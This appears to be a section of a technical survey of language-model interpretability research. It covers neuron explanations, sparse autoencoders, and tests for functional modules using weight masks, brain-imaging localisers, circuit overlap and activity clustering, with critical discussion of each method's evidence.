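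An explanation could score highly and still be too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake. A score of 0.8 therefore shows that the explanation predicts strong activations on a few passages, but is weak evidence that the neuron responds to everything the explanation covers.

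Huang and colleagues counted roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8, about 0.6% of the total, and then tested 300 of them. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and the neuron was active on 64% of these sentences. They also collected text on which the neuron was active, and the explanation covered only 50% of it. Among the 300, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test.

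They also used activation patching to test whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. For instance, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation from the same sentence with a different year, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Across such tests they found little or no causal effect. A model may well spread this information over many neurons, so that changing one does little. If so, explanations of single neurons would be of little use for controlling the model.

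Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718. The comparison favours directions, because the researchers adjusted them to raise the score but did not adjust the neurons. Still, it shows that a layer can contain directions that are much easier for GPT-4 to explain than the layer's typical neuron.

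### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features in superposition, a researcher has to find their directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the following version. For an activation vector x from the language model, the autoencoder calculates the strength of each feature i as

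fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned bias. It then rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the dictionary and b is another learned bias. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty that favours using few features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

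In the pentagon, the penalty leads to the right answer. The vector for feature 1 alone, at strength 1, is also the sum of the vectors for its two neighbours, features 2 and 5, each at strength 1.62. Both versions rebuild the vector exactly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second 3.24, so the first has the lower penalty. The method thus assumes that the model uses the description with the fewest active features.

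Anthropic researchers first applied the method to a one-layer transformer, in October 2023. Its feed-forward layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoder split their activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. To check such a feature, the researchers calculated how much more likely a token was to belong to the matching set when the feature was active. This worked for Arabic script because its characters are easy to list, but it does not work for abstract concepts. It was unclear whether the autoencoder method would scale to models people use.

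Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They used the running vector halfway through the model instead of the feed-forward neurons, partly because it is shorter and so takes less compute to process. They trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
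|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance of the original ones, so the features left up to 35% of it unexplained.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, but it also responded to images of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some responded to both discussions of a concept and examples of it, such as discussions of software security flaws and code containing them.

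To test how specific a feature was, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature matched its description. For four features chosen for their clear meaning, strong activations always matched the description. Weak activations were less specific, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds to all the text it should, a test that many of the GPT-2 XL explanations had failed.

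The researchers also tested the effect of changing features. When they set the bridge feature far above its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is stronger evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But the feature never reaches that value in normal use, so the result does not show how the model uses the direction at ordinary strengths.

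### Objections to the method

An autoencoder will produce a dictionary for any set of vectors, so researchers need to know whether its features come from what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models with autoencoders trained on copies with randomized weights. A random copy has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as the trained model's, the scores cannot show that a feature reflects learning.

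They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to explain 100 features from each autoencoder. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked and had it predict, from the explanation, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of model about equally well. The scores fell to near chance only in a control in which each occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

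In most of the random copies, each word still has the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers transform it in a fixed way. The control suggests that an autoencoder can therefore find features for single words, which are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues propose that language is already sparse, because any given word or concept is rare, and that random networks preserve or increase this sparsity.

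Heap and colleagues also found differences that the scores don't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies did not become more complex in later layers. The scores of trained and random models also differed more in the smaller models, and the Anthropic researchers had found a clear difference for their one-layer transformer. The objection therefore applies to using average scores as evidence, and does not settle whether particular features are real. It also does not apply to steering results such as the one with the bridge, because a random network produces no meaningful text to steer.

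In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI hoped that features from its autoencoders would help to monitor and steer language models, and planned to test this. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results on a practical task of this kind, detecting harmful requests. Simple linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, especially on kinds of text absent from the training data. As a result, the team gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

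One reply is that the task favoured the simple classifiers, which need labelled examples of a concept researchers already have in mind, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. That would explain at most part of the result. If the dictionary contained a clean feature for harmful requests, a classifier using it should have done about as well as one trained on the raw activations. Either the dictionary lacked such a feature, or the autoencoder lost useful information when it rebuilt the activations.

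Overlapping features also make it harder to trace how a model computes its answers. When the directions of two features are not at right angles, the weight connecting them may be nonzero only because of the overlap and serve no useful purpose in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general. Researchers can partly avoid them by tracing only the features that affect one answer to one prompt, but the resulting circuit explains only that answer.

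By late 2026, researchers were still using sparse autoencoders, and some were clustering the features into larger groups, but the case for replacing neurons with features had weakened. In 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* disputed the claim that features are much easier to interpret than neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that neurons work well enough for tracing circuits, and other researchers questioned whether superposition explains why neurons are polysemantic.

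## The first tests for functional modules, 2020 to 2025

Engineers have often built networks from separate, hand-designed parts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) that this practice assumes a network without such parts will not become modular by itself. Around 2020, several research groups tested that assumption on ordinary networks.

Some of the first tests clustered neurons by their connections. They treated a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and looked for clusters of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) among the studies that found some modular structure in image classifiers and LSTMs, though nobody had designed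 it.

Csordás and colleagues had two objections to clustering. First, a cluster of strongly connected neurons may not have a function of its own, so finding clusters does not show that different clusters perform different functions. Second, two tasks can share a neuron but use different incoming weights, in which case the neuron only carries different signals at different times. A method that assigns whole neurons to clusters can miss this separation.

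### Learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues searched instead for the individual weights that a given task needs. They trained a network, froze its weights, and gave each weight wᵢ a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it:

probability of keeping wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

At each step of the search, the program draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove) for every weight with this probability and runs the network with the remaining weights. It then adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce

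loss = error on the chosen task + α Σ lᵢ.

The second term pushes every probability down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would increase the error. All weights start with a 90% chance of being kept, and at the end the researchers keep those above 50%. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the mask. It cannot contain fractions, because they would let the search rescale the weights and build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

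Learning which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask might pick out weights that can do the task even though the full network does it in another way. To check this, Csordás and colleagues also inverted masks, removing only the weights that a mask had kept, to see whether the network then failed at the task.

The researchers expected a modular network to use different weights for different functions, and to reuse the same weights when it needs one function in two places. To test the first expectation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a simple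 feed-forward network and set the extra input to multiplication, the network tended to add. An LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

In the second test, the networks had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The table shows the accuracy of the feed-forward network. Guessing would score 1%.

| Weights left in the network | a + b | c + d |
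|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but both sets of weights do addition, which the network had learned twice. A double dissociation can therefore show that two sets of weights are separate without showing that they handle different kinds of task. Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether tasks shared weights depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They suspect that it is hard for networks to route data from different places to one shared module, because the same weights must both move the data and transform it.

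Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in language. In the SCAN dataset, a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then learned masks on a subset that included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. The subset still contained all the rules, since it included combinations of other verbs. If the networks had used general rules, the masks would have kept the weights needed for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, so the original networks must have relied on weights specific to those combinations.

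The strongest evidence for specialised weights came from image classifiers. The researchers learned masks on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with one class left out, which removed the weights that only that class needed. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

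### Groups of neurons in T5

Zhang and colleagues tested for functional modules among the feed-forward neurons of transformers trained on large amounts of text. They examined T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, a similar model that splits some of its feed-forward layers into 16 groups of neurons called experts. In each of these layers, a small router sends each token to one expert, a design called a mixture of experts. The designers of such a model divide the neurons into groups but don't decide what each group will do.

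To score the neurons, Zhang and colleagues used 576 yes-or-no problems. Of these, 529 are about which of two senses a word has in a sentence, and 39 are about whether a certain kind of fact is correct. The other eight come from standard tests of language understanding, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each text, they took a neuron's highest activation on any word, then ranked the texts by this value. The neuron's score is the average precision of this ranking. To calculate it, they took the share of correct ("yes") texts among those ranked up to and including each correct text, then averaged these shares. If the ranking of four texts is yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if every correct text ranks above every incorrect one.

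The best neurons of the trained models scored much higher than those of untrained copies with random weights. Zhang and colleagues then picked the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every problem and measured how much these sets overlapped. In the untrained copies, about 1% of the neurons in one set were also in another, as expected by chance. In the trained models, the overlap was larger, especially between problems in the same family. The researchers took this as evidence that training produces groups of specialised neurons.

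Part of this overlap may come from how they built the problems. A word with four senses gives six pairs of senses, and each sense appears in three of them, so a neuron that detects one sense will do well on three problems. The comparison with untrained copies does not rule this out, because an untrained network probably has few neurons that detect word senses. Zhang and colleagues also found neurons that did well in more than one family, particularly on both facts and language-understanding tasks.

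To test whether specialised neurons cluster together, the researchers used an existing method to sort the neurons in each layer of the trained T5 model into 16 groups, called experts, by how they correlate. The sorting doesn't change the model, which still runs all its neurons on every token. The researchers called an expert functional for a family of problems if it contained significantly more of that family's top neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

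| Functional experts in T5 | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, correlated groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Randomly chosen groups also often passed the test in the trained model. The test treats the problems in a family as independent, but one neuron can do well on many of them, so a random group can pass by containing a few such neurons. The last two rows therefore give the fair comparison. The correlated groups were only slightly better than random ones for word senses, but the difference was much larger for facts and language tasks.

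The groups were also far from pure. In the average functional expert for language tasks, the top 1% of neurons for a given task were 3.3 times as common as elsewhere, so they made up about 3.3% of the expert's neurons. Even if the top sets for all eight tasks did not overlap, they would together include only about 26% of the expert's neurons, leaving about three quarters outside all of them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether T5 needs these groups. They divided each layer into 96 smaller experts, ranked them by their scores on four language tasks, and added random noise to the top 10% in the last four layers, about 3% of all the experts. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about chance. Adding noise to the same number of individually chosen top-scoring neurons lowered accuracy less, at least when they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons. They concluded that the neurons in an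 expert work together.

This shows that the groups matter, but not that they are modules. The noise also caused large drops in performance on five tasks that the researchers had not used to choose the experts, so the researchers may have found neurons that every task needs. To show specialisation, they would have needed a double dissociation between the experts for different families of problems. They also retrained Switch Transformer on each task with the router limited to some of the experts. Average performance was 74.45 with the functional experts alone, 72.78 with an equal number of other experts and 73.23 with all of them. The functional experts did better, as expected, but the other experts did almost as well.

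They also retrained both models from scratch to see when the groups form. At regular intervals, they ranked the experts by their score on each problem and compared each ranking with the previous one. The rank correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for single neurons. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a transformer first settles on a coarse division into modules and then refines the neurons within them. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference. An expert's score should fluctuate less than a single neuron's because it is an average over many neurons, but random groups of the same size took longer to settle than the experts. In T5, however, the researchers had defined the experts by how the neurons behaved at the end of training, so the result does not show that anyone could have found the same groups early on.

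*Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the claim to newer models, reporting specialised neurons and functional groups in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues call such groups "emergent bricks" and hope developers can save computation by running only the bricks an instruction needs. But they allow a brick to be anything from one neuron to an entire model, so finding bricks is only weak evidence about the size of a model's functional units.

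The researchers in both studies chose the categories themselves. Zhang and colleagues admit that theirs are coarse and may not suit transformers. From 2024, other researchers grouped neurons by their activity without naming any functions in advance.

### A localiser borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a standard procedure called a localiser. They scan people who read sentences and then lists of invented words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas make up the "language network". People with damage confined to this network lose much of their language but largely keep the ability to do arithmetic, reason and understand what others think.

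AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models. They ran each model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then scored every unit by a t-value:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation on the two sets. A high value means that the unit responds more to sentences and does so consistently. They took the top 1% of units as the model's language network. Their units are the entries of the running vector after each layer, and not feed-forward neurons. A model with 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 entries has 131,072 such units, so its language network contains about 1,311.

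The selected units' responses to new texts were similar to those of the human language network. The units were most active on normal sentences and less active on scrambled sentences or sentences with invented words in place of the content words. They were also more active on ordinary language than on equations and computer code. Small sets of these units predicted brain recordings better than random sets of the same size.

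To test whether the models depend on these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero in ten models and compared the effect with zeroing random units. On three collections of language tests, zeroing the 0.125% of a model's units chosen by the localiser lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence correctly when a random 1% were zeroed instead.

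The models clearly depend on these units more than on random ones, but this is only half of what a double dissociation requires. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can no longer understand its input, so it fails at every task that is given in words. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a language module from units that the model needs for everything.

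They also tried two localisers for other abilities. The one for demanding reasoning contrasted hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. The one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. They then zeroed the top 1% of units in ten models and tested the models on mathematics questions and on stories about people who do or do not know that an object has moved.

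Only three models did worse on hard mathematics questions than they did after random damage, and only four did worse on the social questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues report statistically significant effects within these groups, but they formed the groups by looking at which models showed the effect, so the significance tests are hard to interpret.

A larger follow-up did not find the effect. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units, a random 1%, and the 1% with the lowest activation. Zeroing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the others on any of the six tests, and on one set of mathematics questions, zeroing the least active units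 hurt it most. On all three social tests, zeroing the units from the arithmetic localiser hurt performance more than zeroing those from the social one. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stories and problems were too narrow, or that the outputs of whole layers are the wrong place to look.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, question whether even the language result shows a language network. They point out that some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation may pick out these units, and rounding their values, let alone setting them to zero, makes models break down. The damage might therefore be no evidence of a language network.

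The objection is plausible but unproven. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so large activations alone would not get a unit selected. But units with large activations may also happen to differ consistently between sentences and non-words, and comparing the localised units with random ones cannot rule this out. A better control would remove units whose activations are just as large but no higher for sentences than for non-words.

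Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. They used the distinction between "formal" and "functional" competence from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence covers the rules and patterns of language, which the paper links to the brain's language network. Functional competence is what people need to use language for a purpose, such as reasoning or knowing facts. The five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject, forming the plural of an invented word like "trult", and completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower". The five functional tasks included naming capitals, keeping track of which object is in which box, and choosing a year later than a given one.

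For each task and each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do most of the work. They used a more accurate relative of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered input, to rank the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They then kept the highest-ranked connections and gave all the others the values they take on the altered input. A circuit's faithfulness is

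F = (circuit's score − score on altered input) / (full model's score − score on altered input).

If the full model scores 4 and falls to −4 on the altered input, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8 / 8 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues added connections until each circuit reached 0.85. The average circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, and the average circuit for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Unlike ablation alone, this method shows that the selected parts are nearly sufficient for the task.

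They then compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another. The medians are below.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
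| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

All three overlaps were low, though nearly all pairs of tasks overlapped more than randomly chosen connections would. If a model had one language network for all formal tasks, the first overlap would be high and the last close to zero. For two circuits of 1,000 connections each, an overlap of 0.15 means that they share about 260 connections, and 0.11 means about 200. The formal tasks had barely more in common with each other than with the functional ones. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Overlaps among three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

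The formal tasks in this comparison range from plurals to kinds of flower, and more closely related tasks may share more parts of the model. The December 2025 paper *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* reports that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether the functional circuits overlap with the formal ones only because every task was written in words. They added simple arithmetic written in symbols and a task in which the model repeats a random token. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average. Every circuit used all the feed-forward layers, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between those layers. Removing these common connections from the comparison lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

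Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to a division. Both formal and functional circuits did other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole heads and layers, or from single entries of the vectors that these parts produce. Two circuits that share few connections can still do each other's tasks to some extent if the shared connections have large effects. But the typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the full model's performance on another formal task.

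Hanna and colleagues therefore accept that formal and functional mechanisms differ, but not that language has a single region. They also caution that a threshold other than 0.85 might change the results, and that a circuit can score well on another task by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. They had only five tasks of each kind, so they could not tell how far the division extends. Han and colleagues took up that question in 2026 with 46 tasks.

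## Groups found by clustering activity, 2024 to 2026

In a clustering study, researchers record a model's activity on many texts, use an algorithm to group the parts that tend to be active together, and then work out what each group does. This method can reveal divisions that nobody has thought of, unlike tests with localisers and circuits, which start from chosen categories.

### Parts that are active together

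Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered the features of a sparse autoencoder. It had about 16,000 features for the running vector at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active in each block. Of the five measures they tried for how closely two features go together, the phi coefficient worked best:

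φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a) b(N − b)).

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. Out of N blocks, the first feature is active in a and the second in b. Suppose each is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. By chance they would share about 10 blocks, and an overlap of 10 gives φ = 0. If they share 50, φ is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000 = 0.44.

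A standard algorithm then divided the features into two groups, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A second run, with three groups, split the English features into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. The group for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures.

Li and colleagues called these groups "lobes" because features in the same group also tend to have similar directions. To check this, they clustered the features again by direction alone and compared the two sets of groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level they got with shuffled labels. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. With 16,000 features, even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from chance, so these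 figures show that the agreement is real but don't measure how close it is.

Such groups may reflect the texts more than the model. In 256 tokens of code, a feature for brackets and a feature for error messages will often both be active, even if neither affects the other. The features that Heap and colleagues found in networks with random weights would probably form similar groups, because many of them respond to single words, and words used in code occur together. The similar directions are harder to explain this way, because there is no reason to expect related words to have similar directions in a random network.

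Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from brain imaging called independent component analysis. It assumes that the signal measured at each place in the brain is a mixture of signals from several networks:

xⱼ(t) = Σₖ aⱼₖ sₖ(t),

where xⱼ(t) is the activity at place j and time t, sₖ(t) is the activity of network k, and aⱼₖ is how strongly network k affects place j. The algorithm knows only the left side. It looks for networks whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. In the earlier example of two neurons that carry s + t and s − t, it could recover s and t if the two quantities vary independently. Researchers then count the places with the largest aⱼₖ as members of network k, so one place can belong to several networks.

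For a language model, Liu and colleagues replaced time with the sequence of tokens, and places with the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They use "neurons" to mean these outputs, which are the entries of the vector that a layer adds to the running vector, rather than the layer's hidden units. GPT-2 has 9,216 such outputs.

Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from a sample of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, then analysed new texts one at a time and counted how often a template reappeared. A network counted as a match if the outputs it shared with the template made up more than 20% of all the outputs in the two combined. Across all templates and kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to capture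 them. But the drop could also mean that the method does not find stable networks in larger models.

### Sorting neurons and inputs at the same time

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped feed-forward neurons and input texts jointly. They defined a module as a set of neurons paired with a set of inputs on which those neurons are unusually active, and assigned every neuron and every input to exactly one module. With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance what the functions are, as they would if they chose texts that use a particular function to find its neurons.

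They start from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. To fill in an entry, they average the size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, over all the tokens of the input. They then rescale each row to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An entry of 2 therefore means that the neuron is two standard deviations more active on this input than it usually is. For K modules, where module k has nₖ neurons and sₖ inputs, the algorithm tries to maximise

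score = M × B, with B = K / Σₖ (1 / nₖsₖ).

M is the average of all table entries whose neuron and input are in the same module. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which is low if any module is tiny. Without B, the algorithm could get a high M from one huge module and several tiny ones. With 100 neurons, 100 inputs and two equal modules, B is 50 × 50 = 2,500. If one module has 90 neurons and 90 inputs and the other has 10 of each, B falls to about 198, so M would have to be more than 12 times higher to make up for it.

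There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm improves one step by step:

1. It makes a first division with a simple clustering method.
2. It takes each neuron in turn, calculates the score with that neuron in each of the K modules, and moves it to the best one.
3. It does the same for each input.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full round changes nothing.

The result is a division that no single move can improve, which need not be the best one possible.

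Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The inputs were 8,400 instructions of seven kinds: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 to find the modules and kept 1,400 for testing. They also ran five standard clustering methods for comparison. To measure how much information the modules carry about an input, they trained a simple classifier to predict the input's kind from K numbers, its average activation in each module. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

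| Method | Score, 10 modules (millions) | Classifier accuracy, 10 modules | Classifier accuracy, 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 12.9 | 69.1% | 78.8% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 7.1 | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 7.5 | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.6 | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 12.4 | 64.4% | 76.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 20.8 | 74.3% | 81.4% |

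The comparison in the first column is unfair because only the new method is designed to maximise this score. The classifier is a better test, since none of the methods used the seven labels. On that test, the new method beats the best alternative by only 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the modules' activity clearly depends on the kind of instruction, but this is nearly as true of the groups found by older methods. Yu and colleagues did not compare the modules with random groups of neurons.

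Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving a language model the inputs that activated each one most and asking what these had in common. When they divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10 modules, one was for writing in general and one for algorithmic programming. With 20, there were three writing modules (creative, formal and professional), and the programming neurons were split into groups such as code analysis and debugging, and software and system programming. They take this as evidence that the model's functions form a hierarchy.

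They also found that modules were concentrated at different depths. The neurons for algorithmic programming were most numerous in layer 23 and those for role-playing in layer 26, while the writing neurons were spread across the middle layers.

### What the groups might follow

Researchers set the number of groups in all three studies. Yu and colleagues used 5, 10, 15 and 20, and their method does not determine which is right. An algorithm that has to return 20 groups instead of 10 must divide the neurons more finely, so finding three writing modules is not by itself evidence that the model separates three kinds of writing. If the original writing module had really split, most neurons in the three modules would have come from it. Yu and colleagues do not report how many did, and they infer the hierarchy from labels and maps of the neurons.

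A clustering algorithm returns groups even when the data contain none. If every entry in Yu and colleagues' table were independent random noise, and each neuron were assigned to whichever of ten equal groups of inputs activated it most, the average entry within modules would be about 0.06. Yu and colleagues report 0.784 for the 3-billion-parameter model, so chance does not explain their groups. But the comparison shows only that some neurons respond more strongly to some kinds of input than to others, and inputs can differ in many ways besides the function they require.

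The choice of inputs may explain part of the separation. Yu and colleagues kept only instructions that belonged to exactly one of their seven kinds, and took 1,200 of each. The excluded mixed instructions, such as a request to explain a proof in verse, would show whether the model combines writing and mathematics or handles them separately. The algorithm did not use the labels, but the researchers had already sorted its input texts into separate kinds. The term B also favours modules of similar size, regardless of the model's actual functions.

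Groups can also follow the length or language of a text. In Yu and colleagues' example with five modules, the language model described one as short, direct queries and another as content in languages other than English. The other three were instructions to adopt a role or format, creative writing, and programming problems. Length matters because activity is averaged over tokens, so a neuron that reacts to the opening of a prompt gets a high average on short prompts. With 10 modules, the neurons for information retrieval and direct queries were concentrated in the first two layers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. But Gurnee and colleagues found that early neurons in other models respond to particular word sequences, so these modules may just track how short requests are worded.

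The creative writing module may likewise consist of neurons that merely respond to words such as "character" and "scene". A researcher could test this by removing the module and checking whether the model gets worse at writing stories but still writes good business letters. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report removing the groups of neurons they found.

### Removing groups, and neurons that every task needs

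Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on several tasks, then removed all ten of their networks by setting the outputs in them to zero. This affected less than 2% of all outputs. For comparison, they set a random 15% to zero.

| Task for GPT-2 | Intact | Random 15% removed | Ten networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| What is a news article about? | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
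| Is a sentence grammatical? | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The effect of removing a single network varied widely on the news task. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without a network of 36 outputs, but only to 84.7% without one of 72. In the reverse experiment, GPT-2 did as well on news as when intact with only 1,606 of the 9,216 outputs left, chosen from a larger set of networks.

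The damage was worse in the newer models. On the news task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 71.9% to 0%, and ChatGLM3-6B from 91.3% to 0.3%. Both final scores are far below chance, which Liu and colleagues explain by saying that the models could no longer write coherent, relevant text. The networks therefore contain outputs that the models need. But Liu and colleagues report removing single networks only for the news task, so their results can't show whether any network serves one task rather than all of them.

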